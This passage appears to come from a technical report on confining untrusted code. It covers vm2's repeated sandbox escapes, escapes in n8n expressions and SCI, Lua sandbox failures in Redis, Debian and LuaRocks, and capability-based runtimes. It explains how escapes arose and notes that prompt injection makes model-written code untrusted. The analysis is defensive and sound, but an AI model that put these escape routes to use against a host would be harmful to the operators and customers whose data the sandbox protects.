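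It became the most popular open-source tool of its kind. More than 200,000 GitHub projects used it by 2023, when Vonblankenburg wrote about its end in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*. The CyberSec Guru's *Security Alert* reports about a million downloads a week and lists online coding platforms and low-code automation tools among the tool's users.

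Vonblankenburg, an analyst at the security company Semgrep, found eight GitHub security advisories for vm2 in the year to July 2023, nearly all for escapes, and none in the eight years before that. Seven of the eight appeared within four months. However, AKAOMA's *vm2_project CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* dates the first CVE to October 2021, within those eight years, and counts 12 by July 2023. One entry that GitLab files under 2022 concerns an escape from versions before 3.6.11, a much older release. A project can fix an escape without publishing an advisory, so eight years without one is poor evidence that nobody had found an escape.

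Most of the 2023 escapes came from crossings that the layer did not cover properly. In one, fixed in version 3.9.15, host objects reached the script through errors in unfinished asynchronous work. In another, fixed in 3.9.17, the function that cleans errors could itself raise an error that nothing cleaned. A third, fixed in 3.9.18, involved a host object that JavaScript created unexpectedly because of how its specification defines proxies. vm2's *Releases* credits several of these finds to outside researchers, including SeungHyun Lee of KAIST Hacking Lab and Takeshi Kaneko of GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae.

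On 12 July 2023 GitHub published an advisory covering two more vm2 escapes, this time without a fix. Simek discontinued the project, blaming the growing complexity of Node.js and an escape so complicated that "fixing it seems impossible". He recommended isolated-vm, a library that runs each script in a separate V8 isolate with its own memory. XmiliaH, the main contributor, traced the accumulated problems to Node.js intercepting calls from the sandbox, so that some arguments never got a proxy. Vonblankenburg inferred that the problem was the vm module on which vm2 was built, and that more volunteers might not have saved the project.

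Many applications kept using vm2 anyway. In June 2025, the *vm2* page on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, still carried a notice that the library had critical security issues and "should not be used for production".

### Revival and a run of repairs

Simek resumed work on vm2 in late October 2025 under the title "Resurrection" and moved the version number to 3.10. According to heise's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, he gave no reason for returning after more than two years. Three months later vm2 had another escape, CVE-2026-22709, with a severity of 9.8. It was possible because vm2 had two similar functions for handling promise callbacks, and only one filtered what it passed on. Version 3.10.2 fixed this with a short change, and 3.10.3 added more fixes against escapes.

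A much larger batch came in May. On 7 May Lakshmanan (2026) reported in The Hacker News that researchers had disclosed a dozen critical flaws, one of which bypassed the fix for a 2023 flaw. vm2's *Changelog* lists 13 advisories for version 3.11.0, one for 3.11.1 and three for 3.11.2. News reports put the batch at 12 or 13, depending on whether they counted CVE numbers or advisories, but updating to 3.11.2 added 17 fixes to those in the 3.10 series.

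The three advisories in 3.11.2 are the most revealing, because all of them grew out of repairs in 3.11.0:

- One repair had hidden vm2's internal state from scripts that named it directly but not from scripts that worked out the name while running. GitLab's *GHSA-2cm2-m3w5-gp2f* (2026), dated 8 May, records the earlier flaw as "not fully patched".
- Another repair had changed how the layer wrapped certain values, for the sake of symmetry. The new wrapping let scripts get at raw host objects.
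- A new defensive function kept its notes in a list from the script's own realm, where the script could read them.

The first resembles the problem that syntax-tree filters had with strings in Python. The maintainers introduced the other two while fixing earlier vulnerabilities.

Version 3.11.3 resolved one more advisory, and version 3.11.4 resolved ten. Four of those ten had the maximum severity score of 10, according to heise's *Node.js*. By mid-June, the security company Snyk's page on the library, *vm2*, showed no known issues in the newest version, 3.11.5, and a health score of 88 out of 100. GitLab has since listed at least four flaws in that version, and OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026), dated 17 August, describes an escape that bypasses one of the repairs in 3.11.4. On 27 September, the threat-intelligence site OffSeq (2026) reported another critical flaw, CVE-2026-100721, which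 the maintainers fixed in 3.12.2.

### What a count of the 2026 advisories gives

As of 6 December 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* listed 45 entries for 2026. The summaries of eight describe a way around an earlier fix or hardening measure. Another six concern a gap right beside an earlier repair, or the same fault left in a second place. These 14 entries, nearly a third of the total, come from repairs that did not go far enough.

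The true total is higher, since the list omits at least four other advisories from 2026, two of which also record failed repairs. But many of the 45 are not full escapes. Some let scripts exceed a time limit or memory cap, some only reveal file paths, and many matter only if the application has allowed the script to load a particular module.

### Where the faults came from

Most of the entries result from an incomplete fix, a new engine feature, a host module that affects the whole process, or an unsafe default, and many have more than one of these causes. A few have other causes. In some of these, vm2 compared package names too loosely, so permission for one package also admitted another whose name began the same way.

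Incomplete fixes tend to come in series. vm2 has an option called nesting, which lets a script create further sandboxes inside its own and choose their settings. The maintainers first made vm2 refuse to start a sandbox that combined nesting with a ban on loading modules, but the check did not recognise the ban if a developer left the module setting out. They rewrote the check, and according to a later advisory, an empty list still got through. A repair to the layer's handling of errors also had two separate bypasses. In each case the maintainers had blocked the reported way to exploit the general fault but left others open.

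Scripts can do damage through host modules even when vm2's proxies work perfectly. For example, when an application lets a script use Node.js's module for encrypted connections, vm2 wraps the module so that the script cannot alter it, but the module's functions still run in the host's realm with the host's authority. According to one advisory, a script could change which certificate authorities the entire process trusted. According to others, scripts could read the details of the host's own web requests or load machine code into the process. The proxies don't prevent this because they check objects, and these functions do their damage through process-wide settings.

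vm2's answer was a denylist of dangerous modules. It started with eight names in 3.11.0 and has grown since. One addition covered tools that programmers use to watch a running process, since these also exposed other users' requests. The next advisory on the subject pointed out that two more modules had the same property.

Some of the simplest failures came from default settings. If a developer let scripts load local files without specifying a folder, vm2 allowed every folder and ran the loaded files in the host's realm. vm2's own command-line tool used these defaults and, according to the advisory, provided "no sandbox isolation", though a developer who ran it would have had no reason to suspect this.

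### A runtime that keeps gaining features

The remaining cause is that JavaScript, V8 and Node.js each change while vm2 stays the same. Its maintainers can do least about this cause because they do not control any of the three.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-26332* (2026) concerns a new type of error that can contain other errors. vm2's cleaning function had to be extended to check those inner errors, and also to check the `cause` property, which has been part of the language since 2022 and records what caused an error. A script that caught a host error with this property could follow it to a host object.

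WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that JavaScript engines run alongside ordinary scripts, has caused more trouble as its designers have connected it more closely to JavaScript. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26956* (2026) describes a complete escape through one of the new connections that needs no help from the host application. GitLab reported that the flaw affected only Node.js 25, but the security company Socket found that Node.js 24 was vulnerable too and that the flaw affected every vm2 release from 0.2.2 to 3.10.4, according to a summary on daily.dev. The maintainers removed the feature from the sandbox. Another WebAssembly feature, which Node.js 26 turns on by default, then gave scripts promises with no proxy in front of them. The maintainers removed the two functions responsible, but a later advisory reported a third function that had the same effect.

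A change to the JavaScript engine can allow an escape even when vm2's code and the script's language stay the same, so there is no new feature to remove. vm2 had replaced certain built-in functions with checked versions, and this worked until Node.js 26, whose version of V8 updates those functions differently inside the engine. After that change, V8 kept relying on an assumption about the original functions that was no longer true, which made one escape possible.

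An allowlist would block new functions until somebody approved them, but it would not protect against changes in the engine's internals or a new property on an existing error type, because allowing the type also allows the property. Staying on an old version of Node.js avoids both problems until that version stops getting security fixes, and then the runtime itself becomes the weak point. The developers of rexec and RestrictedPython faced the same situation in Python, but JavaScript makes it harder because the checking layer has to handle every way the engine can move a value from one realm to the other.

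Hardened JavaScript, which locks the built-in objects before untrusted code runs, and V8 isolates are attempts to rely on fewer such details.

### Escapes in n8n and SCI

n8n, the workflow product whose Python step needed so many repairs, has had similar trouble with JavaScript. People who build workflows can put short JavaScript expressions into the fields of a step, for example to insert a customer's name into an email. In December 2025 n8n disclosed CVE-2025-68613. An expression written by a logged-in user could run with the authority of the whole n8n process, because n8n did not isolate it well enough from the runtime.

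n8n tightened the checks. In January 2026 the security company JFrog reported another escape from expressions, CVE-2026-1470, in which n8n's syntax filter had overlooked an old and discouraged feature of the language. CVE-2026-25049 followed in February, covering further escapes that people had found after the December repair. So old features can be as awkward as new ones. An attacker needed an account that could edit workflows, which sounds like a strong condition. It is weaker if the person with the account pastes in an expression that a model wrote after reading somebody else's document.

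SCI, an interpreter for the programming language Clojure, shows that a fresh interpreter does not avoid the problem. It limits scripts to a chosen set of functions, and most people who use it as a sandbox run it on Java. Its maintainer, Borkent, warns in *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* against relying on it where the host is JavaScript. A few of the functions that SCI allows by default can read or change any property of a JavaScript value, which is enough for a script to escape the sandbox. Borkent learned of this through a report about a diagram tool that used SCI. smolagents had much the same weakness in Python.

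### More faults or more searching?

vm2 went from 12 CVEs in July 2025 to 32 in June 2026, according to *vm2 project vm2 Vulnerabilities*. It would be easy to conclude that the revived library is worse than the old one.

The two years before vm2's revival show why its CVE count should be read with care. AKAOMA's figures show no new CVE between July 2023 and July 2025, but vm2 was probably less safe then than at any other time in its history, because it had publicly known escapes and nobody maintained it. The count stayed the same because people had little reason to look for flaws in a library whose author had told them to abandon it.

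People resumed searching for flaws when maintenance resumed. The maintainers have made this easier by publishing a catalogue of known attacks and a numbered list of rules that the checking layer must always follow. In at least two advisories, the finder compared the code with these rules and reported where it broke them. The maintainers also found a way to crash the host while testing version 3.11.0 before its release.

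The count also depends on what vm2's maintainers promise. Version 3.11.0 introduced an optional memory cap, and a later advisory reported two ways around it, which could not have been a vulnerability before the cap existed. The maintainers also began to promise more about the module that starts other programs. According to the vm2 documentation in May, allowing all modules intentionally included this one, and developers should not think of such a configuration as a sandbox. Later in the year, an advisory classified the same behaviour as a sandbox escape because the denylist of dangerous modules omitted that module.

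Some of the faults were new, however. The repairs in 3.11.0 led directly to the holes closed in 3.11.2, and fast work on complicated code tends to produce such mistakes. Most of the increase probably came from more searching, and some came from new faults introduced by hurried repairs and changes to the engine.

That is little comfort to vm2 users, because if the flaws are old, applications were exposed to them for years. A long period in which people searched hard and found few flaws would be better evidence of strength, but there had been no such period as of September 2026.

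The harm done by the escapes is also unclear. Of the 32 CVEs known in June, 25 had a public exploit, but none appeared in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. But a company may not notice an escape inside its own application, let alone report it.

### vm2 as one layer among several

vm2's maintainers do not claim that the layer is airtight. They expect people to find new escapes, ask users to update promptly, and write that vm2 "should not be your only line of defense". They consider it suitable for code from fairly trusted sources, such as plugins by vetted authors, if the application adds other protection such as limits on network and file access. For code from completely untrusted sources, they strongly recommend something with stronger isolation.

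Because of prompt injection, model-written code belongs with the untrusted sources, even though it often comes from a reputable company's model and usually does what the user asked.

Whether the other layers help depends on where they are. In the spreadsheet example, the company could arrange them in several ways:

| Arrangement | What a script gains by escaping from vm2 |
|---|---|
| vm2 in the application's process | The API key, every customer's files, and anything else the application's account can use |
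| The same, with a container around the whole application | The API key and every customer's files, but little else on the machine |
| Script and vm2 in their own container, without the key | The one spreadsheet it already had |

The setup in the middle row, which many people would consider defence in depth, protects the rest of the machine. But the key and the customers' files are inside the container with the script, so vm2 is still their only protection.

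In the last row, the container puts a second boundary between the script and the things worth stealing. Everything that passes between the application and the script has to cross that boundary as data, so the application gives up the main advantage of vm2, which was that scripts could use the host's objects directly. vm2 could still stop a careless script from damaging the program that runs it. It would also force an attacker to find one more flaw, though that is not much of an obstacle if the company runs an old version with a public exploit. But the company has to install urgent updates for a component that nothing important depends on.

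The layered approach therefore makes sense mainly for the vetted plugins that the maintainers mention, where the likely problem is a mistake and the plugin needs quick access to the host's objects. It makes much less sense for model-written code that may be hostile. Developers may also miss this distinction, because the feature list in the same document as the warnings still begins with the promise that vm2 "runs untrusted code securely in a single process". AngularJS's documentation also had warnings, but people relied on its sandbox anyway, so the developers removed it.

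## Lua: a small interpreter inside a large program

Python and JavaScript surround running code with many connected objects, which sandboxes for both languages have had to work around. Lua is a harder test for the claim that language-level restrictions fail, because it is small and was designed for embedding, which means running scripts inside a larger program that decides what they can do. The *Lua 5.5 Reference Manual*, by Ierusalimschy, de Figueiredo and Celes, describes it as a "lightweight, embeddable scripting language". Lua comes as a library for other programs to include, and games, web servers and databases use it to run short scripts.

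Lua avoids much of Python's trouble with names. Its sandboxes have still failed, sometimes because the host program's developers gave scripts access to unsafe features, and sometimes because of bugs in the interpreter.

### How a host chooses what a script can use

A new Lua interpreter can calculate, store values in tables and define functions, but it cannot open a file or start another program. Separate libraries provide those abilities, and the host program loads only the libraries its scripts are meant to have. The host can also add functions of its own.

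The host controls names through a table called the environment. When a script uses a name it has not declared, Lua looks the name up in this table, as the *Lua 5.4 Reference Manual* explains. If the table is empty, the script can call only the functions it defines.

In the spreadsheet example, the company could embed Lua in its application, load the mathematics library and add one function that returns the numbers in a column. A script could then total the column but could not open another customer's file, because it would have no function that opens files and no way to get one.

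Python code can still reach the `open` function after its name is deleted, but a Lua host can keep such a function out by never loading it. Lua values also have fewer links to other objects that code could follow, and numbers have none. So hosts normally set up Lua with an allowlist, which is often short enough for one person to check.

Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory for speed, uses Lua in this way. Applications often use Redis for data they need constantly, such as login sessions. Redis has supported Lua scripts since version 2.6.0, according to Debian's *CVE-2015-4335*. Users send scripts to the server, which runs them in its own process. A script can read and change data through Redis's commands, but it should not be able to run programs on the machine. Redis's developers therefore left out two of Lua's standard libraries, one for using the operating system and one for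 loading more code.

### Policy failures and implementation failures

In a policy failure, the interpreter works as designed, but the rules give the script access to a function or object that is too powerful. PandasAI's filter failed this way, and so did vm2 when it let scripts use modules that affected the whole process.

In an implementation failure, the rules are right, but a bug in the interpreter lets code bypass them. The CPython flaw that affected RestrictedPython in January 2025 was an example. RestrictedPython's list of permitted features was reasonable, but one of them did not work as Python's developers intended.

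Redis has had both policy failures and implementation failures in its Lua scripting. A developer can look for policy failures by reviewing each entry in the list of what scripts can use. This review doesn't help with implementation failures, which can be anywhere in the interpreter's code. Lua is a small language, so the list is shorter and Lua should suffer fewer policy failures than Python. How much its small size reduces implementation failures depends on the quality of the underlying C code.

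### The name that Debian left in place

Redis's developers build Lua directly into the server. Debian, a widely used Linux distribution, instead packaged Redis to load a separate copy of Lua that other programs on the machine could share. Linux distributions like this arrangement because one update to the shared copy reaches every program that uses it.

Reginaldo Silva, a security researcher, found a flaw in Debian's version of Redis in January 2022 and described it in *An unexpected Redis sandbox escape affecting only Debian, Ubuntu, and other derivatives* (2022). Debian packaged two of Redis's extra Lua libraries separately, so its version of Redis had to load them at startup. To do so, it enabled the code-loading library that Redis's developers had left out, which added three names to the scripts' environment. Debian's packaging then deleted two of these names but missed the third, which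 a script could use to load what it needed to run commands on the machine.

The repair was to delete the third name as well. Rapid7, a security company, called the root cause "a simple oversight", which is fair, but the oversight was possible only because Debian had switched to loading a powerful library and then removing names, as the Python sandboxes did. In the original version of Redis, the dangerous functions are not in the program file, so nobody has to remember to remove them. Lua's advantage comes from how a host program normally sets it up, so a host can lose that advantage without changing the language.

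Debian published its fix on 18 February 2022, in Muehlenhoff's *[SECURITY] [DSA 5081-1] redis security update* (2022). Ubuntu, which builds on Debian's packages, followed on 7 March, and Silva published his account the next day. Attacks began on 11 March, according to Juniper Threat Labs, which linked them to a group it had already seen exploiting two other widely used products. The attackers installed Muhstik, malware that uses infected servers to flood other sites with traffic. On 28 March the US government added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, as GCVE (2022) records.

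Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-0543* (2022) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10, but the flaw put fewer machines at risk than that score might suggest. In late April, Rapid7 found about 33,000 Redis servers on the internet that accepted commands without a password. At most about 2,000 of them could have had the flaw, and Rapid7 could not tell how many of those already had the fix.

The operating system also limited the damage. The affected packages ran Redis under its own low-privilege account, gave it a private folder for temporary files and stopped it from running code it had written into memory. The last setting crashed some of the attack tools that Rapid7 tried. None of these settings protected the data in Redis, because the script ran in the same process.

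By June, Debian had gone back to the copy of Lua that comes with Redis. In reply to a bug report about the package, Lamb (2022) explained that the bundled copy had security features Debian needed to fix a different flaw.

### A use-after-free in the interpreter

The more famous Redis flaw, CVE-2025-49844, was a memory-safety bug, a fault that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. It did not depend on anybody exposing the wrong function. Lua's interpreter is written in C, which leaves the programmer to track which memory is in use and for what.

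This bug was a use-after-free, in which a program mistakenly frees memory that some of its code still uses, then reuses that memory for something else. The code's old pointer still works, so the code reads the new data and acts on it as if it were its own.

Lua has a garbage collector, which finds memory a script no longer needs and frees it for reuse. If the collector frees memory too early, another part of the interpreter may still hold its address and go on using whatever is stored there now. The program usually crashes, but an attacker who can influence the new contents may be able to make the interpreter act on them.

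Once a script can change the interpreter's memory, the list of permitted functions no longer matters. The environment table determines what a script can name, and Lua enforces this as long as its own memory is intact. A script that can change that memory can use functions the host never gave it, without naming them, and with all the authority of the server's process.

Researchers at the security company Wiz reported the bug on 16 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that included coding agents as targets the following year. Redis released fixes on 3 October. Wiz's *RediShell* estimates that the bug had been in Redis for about 13 years, roughly as long as Redis has run Lua scripts. OSV's *CVE-2025-49844* (2025) lists every version with Lua scripting as affected and traces one of the code changes in the fix to Lua's parser, the part of the interpreter that reads a script's text. Valkey,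 a separate project that began as a copy of Redis, had the same bug.

*Security Advisory* (Lakhani, 2025), Redis's announcement of the fix, gives the severity as 10. In *redis*, a message to a security mailing list, Schaumann (2025) pointed out that the published inputs to the CVSS formula produce 9.9. Those inputs are the same as Rapid7's for the Debian flaw, except that the attacker must first have an account on the server.

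That condition protects a Redis server with a good password and very few others. Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of which had no authentication. The condition would not protect a product that runs model-written Lua, because the product itself passes the script to the interpreter.

Redis fixed three other flaws in its Lua scripting at the same time:

| Flaw | Fault | Kind of failure | What a script might do |
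|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-49844 | Use-after-free | Implementation | Run code outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2025-46817 | Integer overflow | Implementation | Run code outside the sandbox |
| CVE-2025-46819 | Out-of-bounds read | Implementation | Read the server's memory or crash it |
| CVE-2025-46818 | Shared objects that scripts could change | Closer to policy | Run code as another user of the database |

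An integer overflow happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it, so the program stores a wrong and often much smaller number. If the program uses that number to decide how much memory it needs, it can write where it shouldn't. According to OffSec (2025), the faulty function unpacks a list and is available to every Lua script. In *CVE-2025-46819*, Red Hat rates the out-of-bounds read, which continues past the end of a piece of memory into whatever comes next, as only moderate because it could reveal data or stop the server but not run code.

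The remaining flaw let a script change how Lua's basic types behave, without needing a memory-safety bug. Lua keeps one set of rules for all text and similar sets for other basic types, and in Redis, scripts from different users shared these sets. Redis should have made them read-only but did not. An attacker could potentially run code "in the context of another user", according to Debian's *CVE-2025-46818*. A developer reviewing the list of permitted functions could easily miss the flaw because it was not in the list.

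### An empty environment at LuaRocks

LuaRocks, the main public registry of Lua packages, restricted the code it ran about as strictly as possible and still lost control of its server. Each package comes with a description file, itself a small Lua program, which the website has to run to learn the package's name and version. The site ran these files with an empty environment and a limit on the number of instructions. These restrictions left a language very close to the calculator-sized one that Python's sceptics and optimists could agree on.

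According to LuaRocks' *Security Incident September 2026* (2026), the mistake was in how the website loaded the files. Lua can load a program as either source code or bytecode, the simpler instructions into which an interpreter translates the source. The website expected source code but had not set the interpreter to reject bytecode. LuaJIT, the fast version of Lua that the website used, does not check bytecode for safety, so someone who writes bytecode by hand can access the server's memory directly, even if the program runs in an empty environment.

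Any registered user could upload such a file. Attackers ran commands on the server on 9 July and 7 August 2026, and several hundred automated attempts followed later in August. The maintainers learned of the problem on 25 September, eleven weeks after the first attack, and fixed it the next day. They found no sign that anyone had altered existing packages, but they assumed the attackers had read everything on the machine, including password hashes and the keys people use to upload packages.

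This case is partly each kind of failure. The host program should not have accepted bytecode, and changing one setting was enough to fix that. But accepting it did harm only because the interpreter runs bytecode without verifying it.

The danger was also already known. In June 2015 the researcher Ben Murphy published an escape from Redis's Lua sandbox, which Redis fixed by no longer accepting bytecode. MITRE assigned the flaw a CVE number on the basis that loading bytecode was itself the mistake. *CVE-2015-4335/DSA-3279* (Haber, 2015), a post on Redis's blog, described the underlying exploit as already known and told users that the risk was not considered high. LuaRocks made the same mistake in code that was still running eleven years later.

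### What has to be free of faults

The trusted computing base of a Lua sandbox is therefore much larger than its list of permitted functions. It includes the parser, which processes a hostile script before any of it runs, the garbage collector, which runs without the script calling it, and every function the host adds.

Those additions caused a run of flaws in Redis in 2018, all in libraries that were not part of the standard Lua it used. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, described how Apple's security staff found a flaw in a library he had written to let scripts pack data into a compact format. A contribution meant to add features had introduced the flaw. Apple then found another in a second added library, Sanfilippo found one more, and a team at Alibaba found many others.

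He considered moving Redis to a newer version of Lua but was not sure it would be more secure, and expected it to break many existing scripts. vm2's maintainers had the opposite problem, because the runtime beneath their sandbox kept changing. Staying on an old interpreter gives attackers no new features to exploit but leaves its existing bugs in place.

Lua's small size helps because it means much less C code than in CPython. D'Aprano's defence of Python's strings also applies to Lua, since most of its C code is no use to an attacker unless it contains a memory-safety bug. Redis had such a bug in its Lua parser, which every script has to go through. Larger and smaller runtimes, including V8 and QuickJS, have the same exposure, and researchers have used those two to test whether models can find and exploit such bugs. An interpreter written in a memory-safe language would rule out most of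 these bugs, but it would not have prevented Debian's mistake.

### Thirteen years without a public discovery

One could reasonably object that the Lua boundary in Redis may have been good, since nobody publicly reported CVE-2025-49844 for 13 years. Redis is one of the most widely used programs in the world, and Wiz estimates that 75% of cloud environments use it. The early Python sandboxes failed much sooner, and operating system kernels have had many serious bugs in the same period.

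The bug went unreported for 13 years, which is some evidence that it was hard to find. InfoQ's *Redis Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Discovered after 13 Years* quotes the programmer Matthias Endler, who calls Redis expertly written and says that memory-safety bugs in C "can hide in plain sight". An attacker without much skill or time would probably not have found this one.

The use-after-free bug was 13 years old, but the boundary did not hold for that long. Murphy had a way through it in 2015, and several companies found further flaws in 2018. After the first of the 2018 flaws, Redis reported that it had checked other parts of the program for similar bugs and had so far found none as serious, although the use-after-free was already there.

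Sanfilippo wrote in 2018 that he had designed the scripting engine on the assumption that anyone with access to a Redis server was trustworthy, so nobody had examined the Lua libraries closely for security. That changed when cloud companies began renting Redis to strangers. He was "sure there are much more issues" and thought people had stopped at this set only because they ran out of time. He also called sandboxing "a mouse and cat game". CVE-2025-49844 came to light at a contest that paid people to exploit software.

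The lack of public reports does not establish that nobody used the bug, because evidence of an attack would be easy to miss. Lakhani reported no evidence of exploitation in Redis's own cloud service or from its customers, and there may well have been no attacks. But Rapid7 found that an attack through the Debian flaw left nothing in Redis's default log, and LuaRocks did not notice its intruders until an outsider reported the vulnerability.

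Searching for bugs has also become cheaper. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that Valkey published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026, which it attributes to AI models that search code cheaply. Within two weeks, three researchers independently reported the same use-after-free in a rarely used script debugger. A bug in such an obscure place might once have lasted for years. In May 2026, seven months after Redis fixed its 13-year-old bug, OSV's *CVE-2026-23631* (2026) recorded another use-after-free in the server's Lua scripting. Exploiting it requires certain settings for copying data between servers, and its severity score is only 6.1, but it too affected every version of Redis that can run Lua.

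## Languages and runtimes designed for confinement

The Python and JavaScript sandboxes came after the languages, and Lua's designers left confinement to the programs that embed it. In *Sandboxing Python*, Stinner (2012) wrote that CPython was not designed for security and that Python's dynamic nature made the problem worse. Language-level restrictions may therefore fail only when they were added to a language designed for other purposes.

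There is a good argument for confining code with a runtime designed for that purpose. A Python sandbox has to cut every link between permitted objects and dangerous ones, and its author cannot find them all. A purpose-built runtime starts with none of these links, so a program running in it can calculate but cannot affect anything outside itself until the host supplies a way to do so. The host's developer then has to review only a short list of deliberate additions. If the runtime's authors also avoid memory-safety bugs, an attacker has few options left. A kernel is also a program that checks requests, so it has no obvious advantage over such a runtime.

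### Authority through references

An object capability is a reference that both identifies an object and grants permission to use it. Code can act on an object only if it holds a reference to it, and it can get one only by creating the object or by receiving the reference from other code. It cannot get one by guessing a name or a memory address. Van Cutsem explains in *Designing least authority JavaScript apps* that sharing a reference therefore delegates authority, "under the right assumptions". The aim is to give each part of a program only the authority it needs.

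Python's `open` function, by contrast, accepts the name of any file, and the kernel then checks the permissions of the whole process. Programmers call this ambient authority, because code has it just by running in that process. In a capability language, the spreadsheet script would get an object that returns the numbers in one column, and the script would have no function for opening a file by name.

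The host's developer still has to design that object carefully, because if one of its properties leads back to the whole workbook, the script can access all of it.

### Hardened JavaScript and its proofs

In ordinary JavaScript, any script can change the built-in objects that other scripts use, which is one reason it is not a capability language. Hardened JavaScript (SES) locks those objects before untrusted code runs. It then runs each guest program in a compartment, which has its own global object containing only what the host put there.

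vm2 gave the guest a separate set of built-in objects and tried to wrap everything that crossed to the other side. In Hardened JavaScript, host and guest share one locked set. A guest can follow a link from a value to its type, but it arrives at an object that it cannot change and that gives it no new authority. The host also has to lock any objects of its own that it passes in.

Researchers have proved that rules of this kind can isolate code. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a proof that capability safety implies authority safety. Roughly, a language is capability-safe if programs can get references only in the ways listed above. Authority safety has two conditions:

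- One object can affect another's authority only if their authority already connects them.
- The change cannot exceed the authority of the object that causes it.

If the host starts two guests with nothing in common, neither can ever gain authority over the other.

Proving anything about the whole of JavaScript is difficult because the language is large and irregular. *The Essence of JavaScript* (2015) therefore translates it into a much smaller core language. The paper defines a safe subset of JavaScript and outlines a proof that code in this subset cannot reach the browser's function for making web requests. According to the paper, better isolation would require blocking several other features too, and similar proofs should cover them. *ADsafety* (2015) applied a related, type-based method to verifying a JavaScript sandbox.

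These proofs assume that the core language matches real JavaScript. Only testing supports this match, and it cannot cover every case. JavaScript has also gained features since then, including the error properties that caused problems in vm2, so the model would need to be extended to cover them. The proofs also assume that the engine has no memory-safety bugs, that the processor does not leak data, and that the host passes in nothing by accident.

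In August 2023 the maintainers of Hardened JavaScript fixed a serious vulnerability, CVE-2023-39532, that could let guest code use the host's mechanism for loading modules. Guest code also runs in the host's process, so an endless loop in it can freeze the whole application.

### WebAssembly and its compilers

Compilers can translate C, Rust and many other languages into WebAssembly, which separates programs by memory. Each program, called a module, has its own block of memory and refers to data by its position in that block. A module also declares its imports, the functions it needs from outside, and the host decides what to supply for each; without imports, a module can only compute.

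The module gets no host objects, so it has no references it could follow into the host. A program written in C may still contain memory-safety bugs after translation, but they should damage only the module's own block of memory.

The runtime usually compiles the module to machine code before running it, and the limits hold only if the compiler includes the right checks. The compiler is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the rest of the runtime and every imported function.

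Confinement can fail even in Wasmtime, a widely used WebAssembly runtime written mostly in the memory-safe language Rust. In *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026), the Bytecode Alliance, the organisation behind Wasmtime, announced 12 flaws at once, three times as many as in the whole of 2025. Two were critical, and each could let a module escape. Wasmtime's developers had found 11 of the 12 in a three-week search with AI models.

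One of the two bugs was in Cranelift, Wasmtime's default compiler, on ARM64 processors. Researchers had formally verified the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions by proving them correct against a mathematical model. But Wasmtime 32 had changed the rules, and nobody had updated the model. Once the developers updated it, the verification found the same bug as the AI search.

Crichton (2026), in *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21*, announced a fix for another flaw, rated high. Then, in October, the maintainers disclosed two more critical flaws in Cranelift, both with a severity of 9.9. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) gives the affected versions:

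| Flaw | Platforms | Affected versions | Fixed versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-115889 | All processors | Before 36.0.19; 37.0.0 to 42.x | 36.0.19; 43.0.0 and later are unaffected |
| CVE-2026-115893 | ARM64 only | Before 36.0.19; 37.0.0 to 48.0.6; 49.0.0 to 49.0.3 | 36.0.19, 48.0.7, 49.0.4, 50.0.0 |

The maintainers have not reported any attacks. An attacker would have to get a vulnerable copy of Wasmtime to compile a module they control, which is difficult in some products but not in one designed to run other people's code.

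The April search found nothing new after its second week, but at least one serious flaw remained. The ARM64 flaw disclosed in October was already in version 43.0.1, which the maintainers released with the April fixes.

### V8 isolates with a process around them

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript and WebAssembly programs on Cloudflare's servers. It separates customers with V8 isolates, which are instances of Google's JavaScript engine that each have their own memory for objects. Two isolates can share a process, but code in one has no references to objects in the other.

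Cloudflare runs many customers' programs in one process mainly to save money. According to its *Security model*, each machine has to hold thousands of customers' programs, and giving each one its own process could easily multiply the processor cost by ten. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta promote isolates for model-written code for the same reason. An isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes, whereas a typical container takes hundreds of each.

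A Worker cannot open local files, because Cloudflare provides no function for it. The kernel further restricts the process holding the isolates, giving it an empty filesystem and no direct network access. To reach the internet, a Worker must go through a separate local program that checks each request. Another program, the supervisor, fetches customers' code only for requests that carry the right encryption key.

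This arrangement relies on V8 to separate customers who share a process and on the kernel to protect the rest of the machine. If an attacker breaks out of an isolate, other customers' data in the same process may be exposed even though the disk is not. Cloudflare reduces that risk by keeping less trusted customers in different processes from more trusted ones. Customers give up native programs, multithreading, local files and an accurate clock.

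Varda and colleagues concede that security bugs in V8 are "more common than security bugs in typical hypervisors". Cloudflare therefore installs V8 fixes within a day, and it has also added protection against bugs it does not know about. Corry and Gupta, in *Safe in the sandbox*, describe two measures:

- **Memory protection keys.** The processor labels each isolate's memory with one of about 12 keys and stops code that uses the wrong one. With randomly assigned keys, a stray read into another isolate would fail about 92% of the time, since two isolates sometimes have the same key.
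- **The V8 sandbox.** V8 stores most references as short distances from a starting point. If an attacker corrupts one, it still points inside the attacker's own region. Cloudflare also arranges the keys so that nearby regions never share one, which closes the remaining 8% gap for certain attacks.

Neither measure changes what a script may ask for. They limit the damage when V8 itself has a fault.

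Isolates have also failed even when V8's rules had no flaw. Modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start executing them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work can leave traces that affect how long later operations take. Spectre is a class of attacks that use those traces to infer secret data. Capability rules don't stop these attacks because the program never reads the secret directly.

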